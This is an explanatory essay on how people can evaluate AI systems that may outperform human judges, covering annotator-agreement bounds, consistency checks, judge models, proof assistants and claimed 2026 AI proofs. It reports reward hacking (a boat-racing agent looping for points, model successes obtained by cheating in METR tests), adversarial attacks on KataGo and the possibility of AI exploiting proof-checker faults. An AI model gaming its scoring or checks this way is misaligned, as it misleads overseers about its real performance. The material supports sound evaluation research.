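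Both limits are estimated from a finite number of items, so the method also has to allow for sampling error. The chance that an agreement rate measured on N items is too high by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). For an error of 2 percentage points, this bound is about 0.03% with 10,000 items and 23% with 1,821. The method divides the gap between the two limits into an error allowance for each. It then subtracts from 1 the chances that each error exceeds its allowance, which gives the confidence that the classifier is better.

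Even a successful comparison shows only that the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator. The method does not compare the classifier with the annotators' majority vote, which may be more accurate than any single annotator.

### Coloured shapes and two language tasks

Xu, Walder and Xu tested the method on computer-drawn pictures, for which the true answers were known. Each picture showed 20 to 40 partly overlapping objects. Ten workers from Mechanical Turk named the most common colour in each of 100 pictures, choosing from three, and the most common shape in another 100, choosing from five. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% about shapes. On pictures that another worker had got right, these figures rose to 85.0% and 58.6%, as the assumption behind the annotators' maximum requires.

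Two image-recognition programs, one trained on 512 generated pictures and the other on 128, did the same tasks. Where the workers' pooled answer was wrong, both programs got every colour right. The stronger program got 89.5% of the shapes right and the weaker one 57.9%, which would fit 17 and 11 out of 19 pictures. The method correctly showed that the stronger program was better than the average worker once there were labels from more than four workers per picture for colours and more than six for shapes.

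The workers' mistakes came from miscounting. The programs had learned from computer-generated pictures whose contents were known from the generation process, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The experiment therefore confirms the assumption about the classifier in a case where there was little reason to doubt it.

Next, they applied the method to published scores on two language tasks. In language inference, the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In sentiment classification, it rates how positive a sentence from a film review is, using two or five categories.

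| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Annotators' maximum, simple / strict | Best system's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 10,000 | 5 | 0.879 / 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Sentiment, two categories | 1,821 | 3 | 0.939 / 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five categories | 2,210 | 3 | 0.660 / 0.790 | 0.591 |

The best systems beat even the strict limit on language inference and two-category sentiment. Xu, Walder and Xu report a confidence of 0.9999 for language inference and 0.62 for sentiment, but they calculated both from the simple limit. With the strict limit, the same formula gives about 0.71 for language inference. For sentiment it gives a negative number, which means no assurance. On the five-category task, the method cannot show whether humans or the systems are better, since a system's true accuracy can be well above its minimum.

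The confidence figures also cover only sampling error. They are valid only if the system does not tend to repeat the annotators' mistakes, and if it does, adding test items will not correct them. Higher accuracy would not prove a better understanding of language either, because systems may rely on the telltale words that *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* describes.

### When the classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes

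Suppose five people label pictures of birds, and a fifth of the pictures show ravens. Three of the five call every raven a crow, the other two recognise ravens, and all five get the remaining birds right. Their average accuracy is 88%, but the majority vote is wrong about every raven. A classifier trained on such votes also calls the ravens crows, so it agrees with the majority vote on every picture but is right on only 80% of them.

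Pairs of annotators agree on 88% of the pictures on average, which gives the average annotator a maximum accuracy of 94% by the simple formula and 95% by the strict one. The method puts the classifier's minimum accuracy at 100%, so it ranks the classifier above the average annotator, although the classifier is 8 points less accurate.

If the disputed birds were crows and the two dissenters were mistaken, the votes would be the same, and the classifier would be right every time. So no calculation on these votes alone can tell the two situations apart, but an ornithologist could do so within minutes by looking at a few of the disputed birds.

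*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* recommends collecting a few true answers to check its assumptions, and warns that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude. Collusion is less likely than shared mistakes that a system accidentally picks up from its training labels.

### How medicine assesses a test that may beat its reference

A laboratory that develops a new test for an infection usually compares it with an established one. If the new test detects infections that the established test misses, the comparison counts them as false alarms. Statisticians can avoid this with latent-class methods, which treat each patient's true condition as unknown and estimate each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests.

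Say the new test is right about 90% of patients, the established test about 80% and a doctor's examination about 70%, whether or not the patient is ill. If their errors are independent, the new test agrees with the established one on 74% of patients and with the examination on 66%, while the established test and the examination agree on 62%. An analyst who sees only these three agreement rates can recover the accuracies. For two tests with accuracies a and b:

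2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for the new and established tests, 0.32 for the new test and the examination, and 0.24 for the established test and the examination. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 leaves 0.64, the square of 2a − 1 for the new test. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the others. A direct comparison would have credited the new test with 74%, but the calculation correctly ranks it above its reference. (The equations have another solution, in which the three are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the analyst has to know that the tests are better than chance.)

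Real tests often miss illness and raise false alarms at different rates, which adds unknowns. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if doctors use both in two groups of patients and the illness is more common in one group than in the other. Each group yields three independent numbers, because there are four combinations of results and their shares add up to 100%. These six numbers are just enough to determine the six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of ill patients in each group.

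Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) gives a method for raters who choose among several categories. Its example is a group of anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. The method first estimates each patient's true grade by something like a majority vote. It uses those estimates to work out how often each rater gives each grade to patients with a given true grade. It then re-estimates the patients' grades, giving more weight to reliable raters and correcting for those who, for example, habitually rate one grade too high. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

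All of this requires errors that are independent given the truth. Among patients who are ill, one test missing the illness must not make another test more likely to miss it. Two tests that look for the same molecule may violate this assumption, because both will miss an infection that produces little of it.

The formula can fail completely when a program has been trained on the established test's results. Suppose the program copies the established test exactly, so both are right about the same 80% of patients, and the examination is right about 70%, with errors independent of theirs. The program and the established test then agree on 100% of patients, and the examination agrees with each of them on 62%. From these rates, the formula estimates that the program and the established test are 100% accurate and the examination is 62% accurate. These estimates fit the three agreement rates perfectly,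 so an analyst can't detect the mistake from them. With more tests, an analyst can look for pairs that agree suspiciously often, but this fails when all the tests share the same errors.

A measurement of a different kind is more likely to have different errors. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people came to trust thermometers without true temperatures to compare them with. At first they could check an instrument only against sensation, and they trusted it if its liquid rose in things that felt warmer. Later they used thermometers to correct sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but the thermometer shows one temperature.

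People's sense of warmth was accurate enough to start developing thermometers, and it did not limit how accurate thermometers could become. This is encouraging evidence that people can evaluate something better than themselves, but thermometers had an advantage over many classifiers, which are trained to reproduce human judgements. The liquid in a thermometer expands for physical reasons that don't depend on how warm people say something feels.

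Thermometer makers also compared instruments with each other. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He could conclude, without knowing the real temperature, that some of the mercury readings were wrong.

### Checking whether answers fit together

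*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests AI systems on sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a system's answers violate the known relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

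A violation also sets a minimum size for the error. If a system gives the same event a 20% chance under one wording and a 60% chance under another, at least one forecast must be off by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the correct value is.

Chess is a good test because programs play far better than any person, but a beginner can see that certain positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns, for example, should not change the rating if neither player can castle. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then lowered it to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

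Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But when Fluri and colleagues searched for large failures deliberately, using an algorithm that kept altering the most inconsistent boards, they found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A program can therefore have a low failure rate on ordinary positions and still make serious mistakes on others.

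The forecasting experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were then current. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
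| The chance of A given B, times that of B, equals the chance of B given A, times that of A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the test with different wordings. Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. This cut violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rule about wording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So a developer who trains a system to pass one check cannot assume that its answers have become more coherent in general.

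Legal decisions are also hard to score, because nobody learns whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have committed another crime. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and to altered versions of them with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court will find a violation of human rights. When they reworded the fact this model had treated as most important, it reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

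None of these checks can show that the answers are correct. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, yet it passes the checks on opposites, wording and conditional probabilities. A system that has learned a coherent but mistaken theory will also pass, just as a clock that is always ten minutes late still gives the right interval between two events. Consistency checks can put an upper limit on a system's accuracy, but setting a lower limit requires evidence from outside the system.

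### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

Peer prediction uses other participants' responses as evidence for judging an answer. Economists developed it to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

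This method can find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a raven a crow and expect 90% of the others to do the same. The 40 who recognise the raven know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to say "crow". The average prediction is then 82% for "crow" and 18% for "raven". Since 40% actually said "raven", the right answer is much more common than predicted, even though it lost the vote. This works because the minority understands the majority's mistake, while the majority doesn't expect so many people to disagree.

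*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. Another model, the expert, predicts a third model's answer before and after reading the source's, and the source's score depends on how much the prediction improved. If the expert gave the third model's actual answer a 50% chance before and 80% after, the source was informative. The expert has to be honest but can be much weaker than the models it helps to evaluate. According to the paper, the method resists deception by strong models.

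A weak but honest expert is much easier to provide than a trusted answer key, and a person or a small model might be enough. But the score measures how well an answer predicts other answers, so if all the models have learned the same misconception, an answer that repeats it can score highly. The Bayesian Truth Serum also loses its advantage in this case, because no better-informed minority remains.

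### What a judge model can save

Researchers increasingly replace human graders with judge models, which are AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that these judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions and the order of the answers, and that most evaluations still treat their verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

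If we know a judge's error rates, we can calculate a system's true accuracy from the share of its answers the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and accepts 76% of the system's answers overall. If the system's true accuracy is m, then 0.9m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.76, so m is 0.8. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of answers with trusted marks.

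The correction works badly for a weak judge. It divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, here 0.7. For a judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.2, so the division multiplies sampling errors in the overall acceptance rate by five. In simulations reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the correction produced margins of error for such a judge roughly ten times as wide as the best alternatives to it did.

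Error rates measured in one setting may also be wrong in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may work better for one of two competing systems than for the other. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two judge models to look for wrong labels in collections of difficult photographs. Together, the judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in some sources of images but almost none in the ImageNet-A collection.

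All of these corrections need some trusted marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most halve the number needed if it is no better at grading than the evaluated system is at the task. An evaluation that would need 1,000 trusted marks without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, no matter how many more answers the judge grades.

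The reason is that a good system makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes as many itself cannot reliably identify them. Suppose a system answers 90 of every 100 items correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, half of its rejections are wrong. The theorem's formula depends on the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, and in this case the number of trusted marks needed falls from 1,000 to about 556. If the judge instead misses five of the wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, about 802 are needed.

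Dorner and colleagues tested whether using models as judges could cut the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. They used two benchmarks, one with multiple-choice questions and one in which experts compared chatbots' answers. The reduction exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

Using a judge without any trusted marks can put systems in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can, in the worst case, misrank two systems whose true scores are almost 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, so guaranteeing their correct order would require agreement above 99%.

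The proof also applies to human judges. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the system they grade, their marks can replace at most half of the trusted answers. With enough trusted answers, people can still measure a system that is better than every available judge. Human marks can replace a larger share where grading is much easier than doing the task, or where a critic can point the grader to the flaw.

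The latent-class calculation for the three medical tests needed no trusted answers because it assumed that the tests' errors were independent, whereas Dorner and colleagues allow the judge's errors to be related to the system's in any way. If the errors of different AI models were independent, researchers could combine several judges and avoid most of the need for trusted answers.

### Mistakes that models share

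Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors are from being independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their errors have a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

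They then had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges, but the relation held for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

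Evaluators often avoid using a model to judge its own answers. This does not remove the bias, because a model from another company may make the same mistakes and so accept the same wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, counting only pairs from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The cause is unknown. The data cover only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

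If it has, combining judges becomes less useful as the judges improve. A majority vote cannot remove mistakes that the judges share, and the same is true with human annotators. Latent-class methods would treat the judges' agreement as a sign of accuracy.

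## Setting goals that people cannot reach themselves

AI models that make the same mistakes are poor judges of one another, but some achievements, such as checkmate, can be recognised without a skilled judge. People have often set goals that nobody could reach and then easily recognised when a machine reached one. These cases show that people can sometimes define and check achievements beyond their own abilities. They do not show how common such goals are, or whether the goals people write down are the ones they meant.

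### Games, measurements and records

A beginner who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game between two programs that no person could beat. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, anyone can count who controls more of the board. The rules of each game determine the winner, so the accuracy of the result doesn't depend on how well people play.

A program can also learn from such a key. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that started with only the rules. By playing millions of games against itself, it learned to favour the moves that its own search had rated highly and to predict the winner more accurately. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. None of its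 labels came from human moves, so it was not limited by mistakes that human players share.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the result with pencil and paper.

When no rule determines the correct answer, people can sometimes score answers against a measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can work out the shape by reading the sequence. The organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years, collect sequences of proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and teams predict the shapes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement. The organisers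 could not have made these predictions themselves. But measured shapes contain small errors, so a prediction more accurate than the measurement would lose marks.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Eye doctors could not tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. The researchers scored it against the patients' records. If they had used doctors' labels instead, the labels would have been little better than chance, and the scores would not have shown the network's ability.

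### Certificates and their limits

Cole's two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone check an answer even if they could not have found it. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube.

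Suppose eight crates weigh 14, 27, 39, 52, 61, 78, 83 and 95 kg, and a driver wants a load of exactly 200 kg. There are 255 possible loads. Someone who names the crates of 27, 78 and 95 kg has given a certificate, and the driver can check it with two additions. With 60 crates there are more than 10¹⁸ possible loads, but checking one still takes at most 59 additions. Some methods are much faster than trying every load, but nobody knows one that is fast for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

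A "no" answer is harder to support, because no single load can prove that none weighs exactly 200 kg. Some "no" answers have a short proof. For example, if every crate weighs an even number of kilograms, no load can weigh 201 kg. But most computer scientists suspect that many "no" answers to questions of this kind have no short proof.

Checking how good a solution is can be much easier than checking that no better one exists. A delivery company can check that a route is 480 km long by adding up its legs, but it has to rule out all other routes to know that this one is the shortest. People can therefore often confirm that a machine has beaten the best human result without being able to tell how much further the result could be improved.

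It can be just as hard to establish that something has no flaws. OpenSSL is encryption software whose code anyone can read, and many websites depend on it. For about two years, until 2014, it contained a fault called Heartbleed that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The code failed to check the length of a message, and a programmer could confirm this within minutes once it was pointed out. A known flaw is easy to verify, but there is usually no easy way to verify that software has none, and a reviewer who finds nothing may not have looked in the right place.

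### Is checking easier than doing?

People who expect humans to be able to supervise very capable AI systems often argue that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), objects to using NP, a class of computational problems, as evidence for this. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. It is easy to write one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every program, whether it stops.

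However, a customer who orders such a program doesn't have to accept every correct one. The customer can demand a proof that the program stops, or reject any program still running after an hour. Either rule discards some good programs but keeps plenty of others. It fails only if nobody can confirm any of the solutions worth having.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this does not fit experience in research and development, where checking work is far easier than producing it in virtually every field.

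Wentworth's example concerns all possible problems, while Christiano's generalisation concerns the problems that engineers and scientists work on, so both can be right. The weakness in Christiano's evidence is that experience includes only the mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. Most fields also check their work partly by using it. If a pump leaks, the engineers build another. Testing through use helps much less when a hidden flaw would do its damage before anyone could correct it. However, if checking were usually as hard as doing, a lot of technology built by specialists should fail for buyers who don't understand it, and most of it works.

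*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, places tasks along a range according to how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. An essay full of doubtful claims can take longer to check than to write. Writing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance can move a task along the range by making every later check quick.

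Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI will improve fastest where people can measure the improvement, and the best-known test results will make it look better at hard-to-check work than it is.

### The goal stated and the goal meant

A perfectly reliable check can still measure the wrong thing. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It was better than people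 at the goal the researchers had stated, but anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing.

The same gap affects current measurements of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if successes obtained by cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the higher figure means little. But the choice between the two depends on what the task designers wanted, which the scoring software could not detect. Scoring software can also make the opposite error, as when the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs.

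Even in Go, a program can win without playing well in the sense people meant. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person. Their early attack won on a technicality, because KataGo stopped playing once it had a clearly won position, but the computer scoring rules gave it no credit for territory that still contained stray enemy stones. Human players would have removed those stones and declared KataGo the winner.

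A later attack worked under any rules. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it generally played badly enough for amateurs to beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

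An average win rate barely reflects such a weakness. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against this attacker, and one opponent in 10,000 uses the attack. Its overall win rate is 98.99%. That measures how the program does against its usual opponents, but people who call it superhuman usually mean that it would beat anyone. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including training the program against the attack and changing the design of its network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

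People could discover this without playing better than KataGo, because the rules determined who had won each game and a second program did the searching.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematical proof should be an ideal certificate, because readers can follow steps that they would never have found, but a long proof can be hard to check in full. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges, which fill about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

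Twelve experts had been unable to settle whether Hales's proof was correct. He wanted more than 99% certainty, so he organised a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a computer could check step by step. The team finished in 2014, after more than a decade, and the computer confirmed the proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017) reports the result. One part of the check, a set of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

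Programs that check proofs this way are called proof assistants. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, and that he uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language. A small component called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

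The guarantee depends on the kernel having no faults. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen a system do this unless someone asked it to. The usual safeguard is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a fault. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

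No proof checker, including Lean, can determine whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Goldbach's unsolved conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, the proof would take one line, because every even number n equals 1 + (n − 1) and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof even though it shows nothing about primes.

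Deliberate tricks of this sort are easy to build. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files that all build without errors. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime. Automated tests expose the files that add an axiom, leave a gap or bypass the kernel. Three files pass every automated test, and only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the problem. Sonny is a pseudonym, but readers can run the files themselves.

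### A proof that nobody has read

The most extreme test of this method so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This problem, open since 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A written version would exceed 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and no person has read the whole argument.

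A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is identical to Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

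*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log that shows roughly how much work the checking took. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof, which would be a concern if the log were the only evidence. However, many other people obtained the same exported file.

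Human judgement was needed mainly to check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib, the statement takes one line: if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. Experts also have to check that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly, which takes more reading but is familiar mathematics. They could do all this years before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis is the clearest example of a goal that people can set and check without being able to reach it themselves.

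Outside experts used a similar division of labour to check another of OpenAI's claims, that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, compared the Lean code with the official problem and said in November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not yet published that proof when the article appeared, so other mathematicians could examine only the code.

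### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions always stays smooth under these equations or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can reach infinite speed, with a written paper and a Lean version. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

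The result shows how a stated goal can differ from the one people had in mind. In OpenAI's proof, an outside force pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this, but most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a paper in which they claimed a breakdown without an outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so outsiders could not fully check the paper.

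In an outside review of OpenAI's proof, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. The two versions also use different methods to bound a pressure term and get different bounds.

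Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and argues that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true but the argument is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked a chatbot to translate the faulty argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof instead. If an AI system keeps trying until Lean accepts something, nothing makes it preserve the original reasoning, and it has to replace any reasoning that is wrong.

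They argue that the Lean code supports the theorem in OpenAI's paper but not the paper's argument, which needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper contains an error. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. That result covers all possible mathematical texts, so it does not prevent a patient reader from comparing one paper with one piece of code, as they did. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

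By December 2026, there was good evidence for the theorem but much less for the written proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, says that people have not verified this proof as confidently as the Riemann proof. Nobody has read the Riemann proof in full either, so confidence in it must come largely from the public checks of its statement and code.

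The Clay Mathematics Institute has not ruled on either claim. In September its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled". The institute's rules require a solution to spend at least two years in print and win general acceptance among mathematicians. In December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the rules predate modern proof checking, but kept to their principles, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can help with correctness, but mathematicians have to study a proof themselves to find out whether they understand it.

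### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% came with some Lean code, which leaves about 400 without any. By 12 November three of those had been withdrawn because of a sign error. Three in 400 is less than 1%, but that figure includes only the errors readers had found in the first five weeks.

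The papers with Lean code can't automatically be trusted either. Xena recommends tests before anyone relies on AI-written code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection. Experts had examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof appeared. A new theorem usually has no such statement, so a specialist has to check whether the formal version and its definitions match the claim in the paper. If a paper has no code, somebody has to read the proof itself.

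## How well people judge work better than their own

Some work can be tested without human judgement. A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has read, and the rules of chess determine whether a program has won, even if no person could have won the same game. Essays, translations, advice and kitchen designs usually have no such test, so a person has to judge how good they are. If a machine produced the work, that person may be less skilled at the task than the machine.

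### Plato's argument about doctors

An old argument suggests that someone without a skill cannot judge it in others at all. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true doctor from a pretender. The examiner would have to find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is correct. Nobody could follow either point without knowing medicine, so only a doctor can recognise a doctor, just as craftsmen can recognise others in their own trade.

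Socrates uses the argument against Critias, who thinks there could be a general knowledge of what people know and don't know. By the same argument, if a program knew more medicine than any doctor, doctors could confirm the part of its knowledge that they shared, but nobody could examine the rest.

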